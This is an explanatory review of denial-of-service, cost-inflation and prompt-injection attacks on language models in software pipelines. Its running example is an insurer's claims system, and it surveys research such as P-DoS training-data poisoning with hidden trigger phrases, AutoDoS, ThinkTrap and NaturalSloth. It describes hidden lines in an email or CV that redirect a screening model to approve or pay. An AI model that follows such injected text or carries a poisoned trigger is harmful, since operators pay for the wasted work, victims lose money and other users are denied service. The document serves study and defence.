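# Denial-of-service and output-manipulation attacks on AI components in software pipelines

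## What an AI component in a software pipeline is, and where it can be attacked

An AI component is a machine-learning model, together with the server that runs it, used as one part of a larger software system. Most such models today are large language models, which take in text and produce text. In a chatbot, a person types a question and reads the model's reply. Companies also place these models between other programs. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to such systems, distinguishes chatbots from integrated applications and agents. In an integrated application, software composes the request to the model and processes the answer. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it choose actions, usually through tools such as a web search or a database query. In both integrated applications and agents, another program, called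 a downstream consumer, takes the model's output as input. This may be a database, a browser, a script runner or a payment system.

A hypothetical insurer handles claims by email. A small program takes each message from a queue, puts the insurer's instructions in front of it and sends the whole text to a model. The model returns a short record: policy number, date of the accident, amount claimed, and a recommendation to pay, refuse or pass the case to a clerk. One downstream program writes the record into the claims database. Another requests the payment from the bank, without human review if the sum is small. The insurer rents access to an inference server (the software and processors that run a model and answer requests to it) and shares that server with other customers, called tenants. Moia and colleagues treat this sharing as a design choice that affects security: a separate copy of the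 model for each customer can be safer but may cost more.

### One claim on its way through the server

Suppose a customer emails an insurer to report a dented door. The server first splits the email and the insurer's instructions into tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers bill for. A token is often part of a word. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the open-source serving program vLLM, describes two phases of the work that follows. In the prompt phase, the model processes all these tokens in parallel, since the whole text is already available, and produces the first token of the answer. In the generation phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on every token before it. This phase ends only when the model emits an end-of-text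 marker or reaches a maximum length.

To avoid repeating work at every step, the server keeps the intermediate results for every token of every active request in the processor's memory. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it, and it grows with each token that the model reads or writes. For OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues put the cache at 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a single request of 2,048 tokens. Newer models can need less memory per token but accept much longer texts. In an example from *Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the cache for 64 simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens each to the smaller Llama 3 model can fill 64 gigabytes. The model itself takes up 15 gigabytes, and the processors typically hold about 80. Memory therefore limits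 how many claims the server can work on at once.

The request about the dented door shares the processor with other tenants' requests. A simple server would collect a batch of requests and hold them all until the longest answer was complete. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the running batch at each generation step, so short ones need not wait for long ones to finish. This works well until demand exceeds memory. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scheduler can then either suspend a running request to free memory, which is called preemption and requires extra work to restore the request later, or stop admitting new requests. The second option can lead to head-of-line blocking. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, and the scheduler does not look past it, every request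 behind it waits too, including those small enough to fit.

Delay is measured in two parts. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer, and time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. Someone watching a chatbot type may be content with a quick first word and a steady flow, but the insurer's database program can't use half a record, so it has to wait for the last token. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial model-hosting platform. Input length mainly determined the time to first token, and output length determined the total duration. Models on the platform processed about fourteen input tokens for every output token, yet generating the output still took most of the time.

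Providers usually charge for both input and output tokens, and more for output. Wang and colleagues use prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a claim with 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs the insurer about a tenth of a cent. If an attacker stretches the answer to 8,000 tokens, the same claim costs nearly 1.3 cents. The amplification factor is the work or cost that an attack causes, divided by a stated baseline. Here it is 12 if the baseline is the ordinary bill and 40 if the baseline is the ordinary number of output tokens. Both figures are correct, so an amplification factor is hard to interpret without its baseline.

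A company that runs its own server pays for the processors whether or not they are busy. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports 42 test runs on H100 processors in which the real cost per token varied by up to a factor of 36 on identical hardware, depending only on how many requests arrived. The cost per token was highest on nearly idle machines. Extra traffic on such a machine adds little to the bill until it uses up the capacity that paying customers need.

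### Why a request's cost is hard to foresee

Operators of ordinary web services can plan around a typical request. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding an item to a basket, for example, takes about the same work every time. Requests to a language model vary much more. In more than 90,000 real conversations with OpenAI's chat service, the same researchers found that prompts ranged from 7 to 911 tokens and answers from 5 to 632, even after they removed the extremes at both ends. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs ranged from about a hundred tokens to about a hundred thousand.

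The wide range in computation per request matters more because the server mostly cannot tell in advance which requests will need the most computation. The number of steps depends on the length of the answer, and Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, note that this can differ enormously even between requests with similar contents. Tracking the length as the answer is generated doesn't help much either. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found output lengths to be "memoryless", meaning that the number of tokens so far gives no clue to how many remain. The server therefore cannot tell from length alone whether an answer that has reached 500 tokens is about to stop or is part of an attack.

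Counting requests is therefore a poor way to measure load. Jiang and colleagues ran four copies of a model and sent each new request to the copy with the fewest active requests, a common rule for web servers. Within two minutes, one copy was overloaded while the others had spare capacity. A limit on requests per minute has the same problem, because it counts a two-line email and a hundred-page attachment equally.

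Some requests to web servers also take a lot of computation. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) describes two old examples: text patterns that take a search routine exponentially long to evaluate, and short XML documents whose nested definitions expand to a billion copies of one item. Those are defects that a programmer can remove, whereas a short question with a very long answer is normal use of a language model.

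### Three kinds of attack

Denial of service makes a service unavailable or too slow for legitimate users. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers "other users or processes", and in a pipeline the victim is usually a process. Junk emails cause denial of service at the insurer when they fill the queue ahead of genuine claims. Another tenant's long requests also cause it when they occupy the shared KV cache, although the insurer's own queue then contains nothing unusual.

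A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for computation that the attacker triggers. Kelly and colleagues defined it for serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand, adds machines as traffic grows and bills for the running time. They knew of no publicly recorded case at the time. The service stays up during the attack. The attacker does not need speed, so a program can send requests for months at a rate that resembles ordinary traffic. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, has since applied the idea to language models in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025).

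An attacker targeting the claims pipeline would send a modest stream of emails that lead to long answers. At the prices above, a thousand of these emails would cost the insurer about thirteen dollars, or 1.3 cents each. To hurt the insurer financially, the attack would need enormous volume, a much more expensive model, or an agent that calls the model many times for each email.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. A claimant could hide a similar line in an email to an insurer, in white letters on a white background, to make the model recommend payment. An email that only lies about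 the damage is ordinary fraud, because it doesn't redirect the model's task. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

Attackers can also use injected text to target the software that receives the model's output. NIST warns about applications that build a web page or a command from a model's answer and run it unsupervised. If the insurer's database program inserts the "policy number" field directly into a command, an attacker who can influence that field can alter the command.

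### Who attacks, and what breaks

An attacker who controls only network traffic can attack without a login. They use machines they control to open more connections than the insurer's mail gateway, or the inference server at its public address, can accept. This attack does not involve the model, and the defences are the same as for any website.

An attacker with a user account shares the server with the insurer. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, a paying customer who cannot see the server's internal state and can only time the answers to their own requests. The attacker cannot read or alter the insurer's claims but can compete with the insurer for memory. The attacker pays for every token used to do this, unless they have stolen the insurer's access key, in which case the insurer pays.

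An attacker needs even less to control content that the model reads. In the claims pipeline, an email address is enough, and the insurer pays to process whatever arrives. The person who writes the content doesn't have to be the claimant. A garage whose repair estimates accompany many customers' claims could alter its estimate template and reach the model repeatedly under other people's names.

The pipeline as described gives the model no tools. If the insurer turned the model into an agent that looks up repair prices at an outside service, anyone who ran or had broken into that service would write part of the model's input at every call. They could plant instructions in that input, or return results that keep the agent making more calls, each of which adds tokens to the bill.

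The resulting harms are outage, delay, cost and wrong action. An outage can occur even when every server is working normally. Many companies add a guard model, a classifier that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges unsafe. If the garage's template contains a phrase that triggers the guard model, honest customers get no decision. Delay is often harmless when a claim can wait until tomorrow, but it causes an outage if the program that called the model gives up after thirty seconds, and it adds cost if that program tries again. Wrong action can also occur while every machine is running normally, and the first sign of it may be a payment that the insurer cannot recover. David C passes on the rule that a model that processes text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The insurer breaks this rule because a stranger's email can trigger a payment.

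The insurer's design partly determines which harm a failure causes. A pipeline that fails closed stops when the model is unavailable. One that fails open carries on without the model, which might mean paying small claims unchecked. One that fails stale keeps using its last good result or configuration, such as yesterday's fraud rules. A circuit breaker triggers the chosen response automatically by stopping calls to a component once errors, delay or spending pass a set limit. The breaker is also a new target for the attacker. Kelly and colleagues observed that limits on a serverless application turn denial of wallet back into denial of service.

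### What the evidence can show

Calculation from memory sizes, token counts and prices shows what must happen if the assumptions hold. It can predict an attack before it occurs, as the 2021 work on denial of wallet did, but it cannot show that anybody has carried out the attack. Laboratory experiments test the assumptions, establish a mechanism and measure the size of its effect under known conditions, but they can be small in scale. Wang and colleagues made some of their measurements on a single 48-gigabyte processor running a model of eight billion parameters. A commercial service with thousands of processors and its own admission rules may behave differently.

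Counts of known flaws show that real products contain the weaknesses, and expert rankings show what practitioners worry about, but neither measures how often attackers succeed. OWASP's 2026 list again ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents.

Only records from running services can show harm to actual users. They are also the hardest to interpret, because operators choose what to publish and an attack can look like ordinary heavy traffic. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to a commercial marketplace for models. For some groups of smaller models, the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried as much as 15 to 18% of the requests, so a sudden surge is weak evidence of an attack.

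Testing a defence requires first deciding which attacks it should stop. A good result shows that the defence stopped those attacks, and reports how much it slowed the system or how much work it refused. An attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it is harder to stop, and a defence can get a good result without being tested against one.

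## What calculation predicts about overload, delay and cost

### How many requests fill a server

The published dimensions of a model and the size of a processor's memory are enough to estimate how many requests fill a server. For each token, every layer of the model stores a key and a value in each of its KV heads, the parts of the layer that produce the cache. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the head dimension is the length of that list. So:

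bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Alibaba's Qwen team reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Counting both keys and values, its cache takes 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes, per token. The model has 32 query heads, which read the cache, and every four share one KV head. If each query head had its own KV head, the cache would be four times as large.

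Wang and colleagues ran this model on a 48-gigabyte card and let the server use 90% of the memory, or 43.2 gigabytes. According to Qwen, the model has 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 16.4 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The remaining 26.8 gigabytes can hold about 180,000 tokens, or slightly fewer in practice because the server also needs working memory. An ordinary insurance claim with 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens needs room for 1,700 by the time it finishes, so about 105 claims fit at once. The same memory can hold only 22 requests of 8,000 tokens, or five of 32,768 tokens, the longest text the model handles natively.

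At the prices used earlier, an attacker would pay at most 27 cents for 180,000 tokens. But memory empties as requests finish, so the time for which each request holds memory matters too. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, add up the cache that a request occupies at every step of its life. For a prompt of s tokens, which the server reads in chunks of c tokens, and an answer of o tokens, the total is:

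s(1 + s/c)/2 + s × o + o(o + 1)/2

The first term covers reading the prompt. The second counts the prompt again at every later step, because it stays in memory while the model writes. The third counts the answer, which grows by one token per step, so this term rises with the square of the answer's length. With chunks of 500 tokens, the ordinary claim uses about 323,000 token-steps. If an attacker stretches the answer to 8,000 tokens, the claim uses 44 million. Its memory use over time is then 136 times that of the ordinary claim, while its bill is 12 times as large.

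Nie and colleagues calculate the highest request rate a server can sustain by dividing the cache size by the average number of token-steps per request and by the duration of a step. A step on this card takes about 50 milliseconds when memory is full, because the processor must read some 43 gigabytes of weights and cache at no more than 864 gigabytes per second. The card could then handle about 11 ordinary claims per second. If one claim in a hundred has an 8,000-token answer, capacity drops below 5 per second. Nie and colleagues prove that above the limit the queue grows indefinitely, regardless of the order in which the server takes requests. In their tests on real processors, the predicted limits were typically within 10% of the measured ones.

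Their proof assumes that the server can move a request's cache out of the way and back without losing any time. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a server that discards the cache instead. This server admits every request that currently fits in memory, but the admitted requests grow and together overflow it. The server then evicts some of them and later restarts them from the beginning. If all requests have the same length, they grow and finish in step, and the overflow repeats in a cycle that can waste up to half of the server's throughput. The waste approaches half when answers are long compared with prompts.

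When a pipeline always requests the same short record, as the insurer's does, its requests are nearly equal in length, but its answers are too short for the worst case. Mixing lengths helps only if it stops the cycle. For two kinds of request with long prompts, the cycle stops when the two answer lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. In the paper's simulations with random arrivals, a backlog built up at rates below the server's nominal capacity. An operator with uniform traffic may therefore have less spare capacity than the formula of Nie and colleagues suggests.

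### Delay near full capacity

Delay rises well before load reaches capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. Handling times vary randomly around a fixed average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The mean time from arrival to completion is then:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − load)

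The damage from a given amount of hostile traffic depends on how busy the server already is. If a server can handle 10 requests per second, an attacker who adds 0.9 requests per second raises the mean response time from 0.20 to 0.24 seconds when the existing load is 5 requests per second, but from 1 second to 10 when it is 9. These are long-run averages, and at a load of 9.9 the queue takes on the order of an hour to build up, so a short burst does less harm. Above a load of 10, the mean keeps rising for as long as the load lasts. At 11, for example, the queue grows by one request every second.

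A batching server differs from this model in several ways. It works on many requests at once, so its capacity is a poor guide to how long one request takes. An ordinary claim needs 200 generation steps and takes several seconds even on an idle machine, whereas the formula gives a tenth of a second at a capacity of 10. Capacity also changes with the mix of requests, as in the earlier example of one long claim in a hundred. While memory is available, a new request usually joins the batch almost immediately, so waiting time stays nearly flat as load rises, then jumps when memory runs out.

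### What a long request does to its neighbours

Wang and colleagues describe both sides of that jump in three propositions. The first covers a server with spare memory and room for B requests in its running batch. If one attacker's request joins, the average delay before a neighbour's first token rises by at most:

(time to read the attacker's prompt) / B

With 16 places in the batch and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, the bound is 6.25 milliseconds. It does not depend on the length of the attacker's answer, because a request that runs for ten minutes holds only one place while other requests pass through the remaining 15. The proposition requires utilisation below 1 − 1/B, here about 94%, so that those 15 places are enough for all other requests. It covers only one long request. Eight would take half the places, and by the same reasoning the rest of the traffic would have to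 fit into the other half.

The second proposition concerns the time per output token. At each step the processor reads the entire cache, including the parts that belong to other tenants, so:

time per step ≈ a × U / W + b

Here U is the number of tokens in the cache, a the number of bytes per token (147,456 for Qwen3-8B), W the speed at which the processor reads memory, and b the part of the step time that does not depend on the cache. On the example card, a full cache adds about 31 milliseconds to a step that already needs about 19 milliseconds to read the model's weights. An attacker who only fills the cache can therefore slow other tenants' output by a factor of less than three. Because the step time depends on U, a tenant can also estimate how full the shared cache is by timing their own tokens.

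The third proposition gives the condition for head-of-line blocking in a first-come queue. If the request at the front needs more memory than is free, the scheduler admits no requests until enough memory becomes free. Suppose 10,000 tokens of memory are free, the front request needs 30,000, and the requests behind it need 1,500 each. Six of the smaller requests would fit, but they have to wait until the front request is admitted.

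To cause this, the attacker has to push total memory use above the size of the cache minus r. If an ordinary 1,500-token email is at the front, the attacker and the other tenants must together occupy more than 99% of the 180,000-token cache. If a 30,000-token attachment is at the front, a little over 83% is enough, so the attacker has less to fill when honest customers send long documents. Wang and colleagues built an attack called Fill and Squeeze around this threshold.

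Running requests continue to grow when memory is full, so the server has to preempt one of them. If an attacker adds d tokens to push the server over its memory limit, and the preempted request has L tokens, the server must restore the cache for L tokens. The ratio of recovery work to the work of triggering the preemption therefore grows at least as fast as L/d. If ten extra tokens preempt an 8,000-token request, L/d is 800. The preemption delays that request and uses the operator's processor capacity.

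This ratio leaves out the resources needed to fill the memory. It also holds only if the server preempts someone else's request. By default, vLLM preempts the request it admitted most recently, which may be the attacker's own.

Wang and colleagues estimate, as an upper bound, that the computation needed to rebuild a discarded cache grows with the square of L. This looks too high for Qwen3-8B. The quadratic part of the arithmetic operation count exceeds the rest only at about 47,000 tokens, beyond the model's native limit. Within that limit, the computation is closer to proportional to L, which is still enough to produce the L/d ratio.

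### Why an agent's bill grows faster than its work

An agent can run up a large bill without producing a single long answer. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program around it usually sends the whole history each time, including every earlier tool result. If the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result has T, the first call contains P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, add these up:

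total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With P and T both at 1,000 tokens, 20 calls use 210,000 input tokens, which cost about 10 cents at $0.50 per million. The amplification factor is 210 relative to the first call, but only 5.4 relative to an agent that sends the starting prompt with every call and each tool result just once.

Doubling the size of each result (T) raises the total to 400,000 tokens, whereas doubling the number of calls (N) raises it to 820,000. An attacker who controls a tool therefore gains more by giving the agent reasons to make more calls than by padding each result.

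Quadratic growth stops when the history fills the model's context window, the longest input it accepts. With a window of 200,000 tokens, this agent reaches the limit at its 200th call, after about 20 million input tokens and a bill of $10. Each further call costs at most 10 cents. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20-call session would cost 2 cents instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate cost that allows for such discounts. The formula also omits the model's own messages, which join the history and raise the total.

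### How retries multiply a request

A program that receives no response usually resends its request. In the insurer's pipeline, this could happen at three layers. The mail queue may redeliver an email, the claims program may repeat a failed step, and the client library that calls the model provider may resend a failed request. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one email can lead to as many as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the model.

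Three attempts is a common default. OpenAI's Python client library retries twice after a timeout, a rate-limit refusal or a server error. *Retries*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the same default for one of AWS's libraries. The total number of requests rises quickly with more layers or more attempts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calculates 64 requests for three layers with four attempts each, and AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calculates 243 for five layers with three attempts each.

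All 27 requests occur only if every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the expected number of requests is 1 + p + p² + … + p²⁶. This is 1.1 when 10% of attempts fail, 2 when half fail and 9.4 when 90% fail. Retries therefore add little load to a healthy system but much more when the server is least able to handle it.

Timeouts are especially wasteful with language models because the model may keep generating text after the program has stopped waiting. In *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer found that the provider had processed one request twice and generated both answers. A reply attributed this to an automatic retry after a timeout. OpenAI's library waits ten minutes by default, but an operator can set a shorter limit. If all 27 of the insurer's attempts time out after 30 seconds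 but the provider still completes and bills each one, an ordinary claim costs 2.8 cents instead of 0.1 cents. Stretching the answer to 8,000 tokens raised the cost to only 1.3 cents.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general framework for this pattern. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) adopts its terms and defines a system as stable if it recovers by itself from a temporary overload. A system is vulnerable if it handles its normal load but a temporary overload, called the trigger, can push it into a state from which it does not recover. A sustaining effect, often retries, keeps it in that state.

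Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A background task cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to fail and retries double the load to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server with a capacity of 10 requests per second and a normal load of 5. The simple queue formula, which leaves out retries, gives a mean response time of 0.2 seconds at that load. In the simulation, each client gave up after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the test when its queue had space for 150 requests, but it recovered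 when the queue had space for 35.

The difference comes from how long requests wait. At 10 requests per second, a request that joins a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and its client gives up long before the server reaches it. The server then does only useless work, and each original request can turn into six through retries, raising the load to up to 30 per second. With a queue of 35, the wait is never longer than 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive before clients give up, and the server immediately rejects requests that arrive when the queue is full. Isaacs and colleagues also emulated the failure on Amazon's infrastructure and obtained broadly similar results, although retries made up a 20% larger share of the traffic there.

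Engineers usually end such a failure by shedding load, which means turning requests away until the server catches up. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs the others. For example, clients retry because the server is slow, and the retries slow it further. In their account, this fault becomes a lasting failure when the system schedules its work badly. The server in their model can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps. It recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows indefinitely. The failure disappears if the server handles original requests before retries, or if clients wait exponentially longer between attempts. The first remedy works only if the server can distinguish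 retries from new requests.

This kind of failure appeals to attackers because it continues after they stop paying for the attack. In the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, 6,000 extra requests over ten minutes caused at least half an hour of failure. Huang and colleagues found that a loss of capacity can also trigger it. Long answers cause this loss. In the earlier example, one long claim in a hundred cut capacity from 11 requests per second to fewer than 5.

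Huang and colleagues identified 21 metastable failures in public incident reports, and retries sustained more than half of them. None of the listed triggers was an attack. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for around 45% of the triggers, and load spikes appeared in about 35% of the incidents.

### Assumptions, and what calculation leaves open

Each result depends on conditions that an operator can check and in many cases change.

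| Result | Main assumptions | What changes if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 22 requests of 8,000 tokens fill the card | One card, 2 bytes per number, no text in common between requests | Compression, shared text or more cards make room for more requests |
| One long claim in 100 more than halves capacity | Memory is the bottleneck, and moving a request out and back is free | Costly preemption lowers capacity further; a limit on answer length prevents most of the loss |
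| Mean time is 1 / (capacity − load) | Random arrivals, one request at a time, fixed capacity, no retries | Retries can keep delay high after the load has fallen |
| A long request barely delays others' first tokens | Spare memory and enough free places in the batch | Waiting time jumps |
| One large request blocks the whole queue | First-come order without looking past the front | Smaller requests go ahead |
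| 20 agent calls use 210,000 input tokens | The agent keeps every result in full, and all results have the same length | Summaries reduce the total; the model's own messages increase it |
| One request becomes 27 | Three layers retry independently, and every attempt fails | A single layer of retries limits the total to three |

These calculations treat the attacker as a quantity of traffic. They cannot show whether a real attacker could open enough accounts to get around per-customer limits, or whether a model would write 8,000 tokens when a stranger's email asks it to. An outsider does not know how busy the server is or how its operator has configured it. Wang and colleagues designed their attack around vLLM's default settings and also tested it on SGLang, another serving program. They list several safeguards that would weaken it, including a memory quota for each customer.

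Motive is even harder to calculate. Zhang and colleagues decline to estimate how common their attack is or why anyone would attempt it. Almost anyone can afford the 27 cents it costs to fill a card's memory, but an attacker who wants money gains nothing directly from slowing down an insurance claim.

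## Laboratory attacks that prolong a model's work and slow its server

The calculations so far assume that an attacker can make a model write thousands of unneeded tokens and that those tokens slow the server for other tenants. Researchers have tested both assumptions in the laboratory. Most of the models they tried write far too much when an attacker prompts them to. Whether other tenants then wait longer depends mainly on how full the server's memory is, and some of the largest published figures do not measure that wait.

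### From sponge examples to poisoned training data

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues began this line of research with *Sponge Examples*, which first circulated in 2020 and appeared at a security conference in 2021. A sponge example is an input designed to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the attack works because two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. For example, a misspelt word may break into more tokens than a correctly spelt one.

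*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts these experiments and reports that energy use and delay rose about thirtyfold on language models whose internals the researchers could inspect. In a separate test, a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Both figures measure how long the sponge example itself took, not whether the service also slowed for other customers.

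Later attacks on language models mostly aim to lengthen the answer by delaying the end-of-text marker. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a 64-token prompt, found by optimisation, that raised LLaMA-2's average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019, a factor of 47. Such optimisation relies on access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers do not disclose.

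Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, first gave seven models 125 plain instructions to repeat, count or write at great length. Average answer length stayed under 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data, the example requests and answers it learns from in a later stage of training.

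Researchers tested an attack called P-DoS through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. For less than a dollar, they uploaded nine ordinary examples and one poisoned example, whose answer was repetitive text as long as the model could produce. On 100 test requests for repetition, the poisoned GPT-4o's answers averaged 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared with 489 for a copy fine-tuned on ten clean examples. Its quality score on a standard set of ordinary questions stayed at 9.4 out of 10, so routine testing would probably miss the change. The attack was less effective with other kinds of text. Answers reached only about 1,400 tokens when the poisoned example was a long article, and about 160 when it was program code.

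An outsider would struggle to use P-DoS against an insurer that fine-tunes its model on past claims. The claimant writes the email, but the long text has to be in the example answer, which comes from the insurer's own records. An attacker could also expect to poison far fewer than one in ten examples in a real collection of claims. A contractor who prepares the training data could do this more easily, as could anyone who publishes a model for others to download. For published models, Gao and colleagues describe a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model write without stopping, while it behaves normally on other requests.

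### AutoDoS and its 250-fold figure

*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, a program that removed the need for access to training data or model internals. It only sends requests and reads answers. AutoDoS uses GPT-4o to split an ordinary question into many sub-questions, so that a complete answer has to be very long. It then tries the resulting prompt on a test model, checks which sub-questions received full answers, and revises the prompt. The finished prompt also hides how much text it calls for.

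The researchers tested 11 models from six families through public interfaces. Every model generated text until it hit its output limit, which was 16,384 tokens for the two GPT-4o models, 4,096 for Google's Gemma models and 8,192 for the rest. These answers were more than seven times as long as answers to normal requests. Prompts built for one model often worked on others, but small changes could make them fail. Changing one number in the disguise cut GPT-4o's answer from 16,384 tokens to 10.

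Zhang and colleagues report a much larger effect in their 2025 abstract, where AutoDoS raised "service response latency by over 250×". This figure comes from a simulated service on two 24-gigabyte graphics cards and is the highest of four results. Latency rose 251-fold for the model Ministral, about 105-fold for Qwen and Llama, and 20-fold for Gemma.

The latency ratio measures how much more server time an average request took, not how long other users waited, so it would be high even if nobody else were using the server. In all four cases, the latency equals, within rounding, one divided by the number of requests the server completed per unit of time. With ordinary queries to Ministral, the server completed 1.707 requests per unit of time, and the listed latency is 0.586. With AutoDoS, it completed 0.007, and the latency is 147.

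The same paper also reports delays for users. Total access time rose from 15 to 277 seconds, and the share users spent waiting rose from 12% to 42%. That implies the wait grew from about two seconds to nearly two minutes. However, the server was small. Eight simultaneous AutoDoS requests crashed it, although 64 ordinary ones had filled less than half its memory.

### ThinkTrap on commercial services and on its authors' own servers

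*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, also assumes an attacker who can only send prompts and read replies. Its program searches for short prompts that produce long replies, whether or not the prompts make sense. It converts a list of 20 numbers into a 20-token prompt, sends the prompt to the model and counts the tokens in the reply. It repeats this for many lists, keeps those that produced the longest replies and generates new lists with similar numbers.

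In June and July 2025 the researchers ran this search through a commercial routing service on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and one from OpenAI. They capped each reply at 4,096 tokens. On four models, the search used no more than 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that reached the cap, and on the others it needed up to 100,000. It cost the most on the OpenAI model, at up to 44 cents, compared with about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and well under a cent on the two smallest models. ThinkTrap produced longer replies than four older methods in nearly every comparison. The exception was Llama 3.2, on which the sponge-example method did better when the token budget was very small.

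A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two replies at the cap plus some shorter ones, so the four models that needed no more than this must have started writing long replies almost immediately. All four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so long replies are normal for them. The paper's subtitle refers to "infinite thinking", but because of the cap, the test cannot distinguish a reply that would have ended at 4,200 tokens from one that would never have ended.

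Most of these prompts work on only one model. Li and colleagues tested prompts found on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. Other Llama models answered them with fewer than 800 tokens, but models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data remained vulnerable and often produced more than 4,096. The weakness therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning data, as Gao and colleagues had also suspected. An attacker may have to search for new prompts whenever a provider replaces its model.

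These experiments did not measure harm to a commercial service. Li and colleagues sent providers a limited number of queries and ran their stress tests only on machines where they had permission. In the first test, they ran the DeepSeek-tuned Llama model on four consumer graphics cards, using Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. They sent 100 attack prompts at ten per minute and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. At first, each prompt added about four minutes of computation. After 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

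This server was too weak to stand in for a commercial one, because even a handful of honest users would have slowed it down. It slowed markedly even when the researchers limited every answer to 256 tokens. Ten such answers per minute come to only 43 tokens per second. By the earlier calculation, a single 48-gigabyte card can handle about 11 ordinary insurance claims per second, or about 2,200 output tokens.

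A second test is more informative because it used eight data-centre processors with 64 gigabytes each, a 70-billion-parameter model and a dedicated serving program. Attack prompts sent at ten per minute brought the service down after several tens of prompts, even with a simple detector for repetitive text. The program handled requests in order of arrival, and nothing stopped a long answer from keeping its processing slot.

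The best-known ThinkTrap result, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, came from "a simulated deployment", according to Li and colleagues' conference slides. Their conference abstract gives the figure right after a sentence that mentions commercial services, so a reader could easily conclude that a commercial service had slowed that much.

### Ordinary requests for pointless tasks

An attacker may not need a search program. In *NaturalSloth*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues used instructions that read like normal requests but set impractical and meaningless tasks. They wrote a first set by hand and had several cooperating AI models expand it into a larger, more varied one. A wide range of commercial and open models consistently wrote far too much in response. The effect grew when the researchers added jailbreak techniques, which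 are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training.

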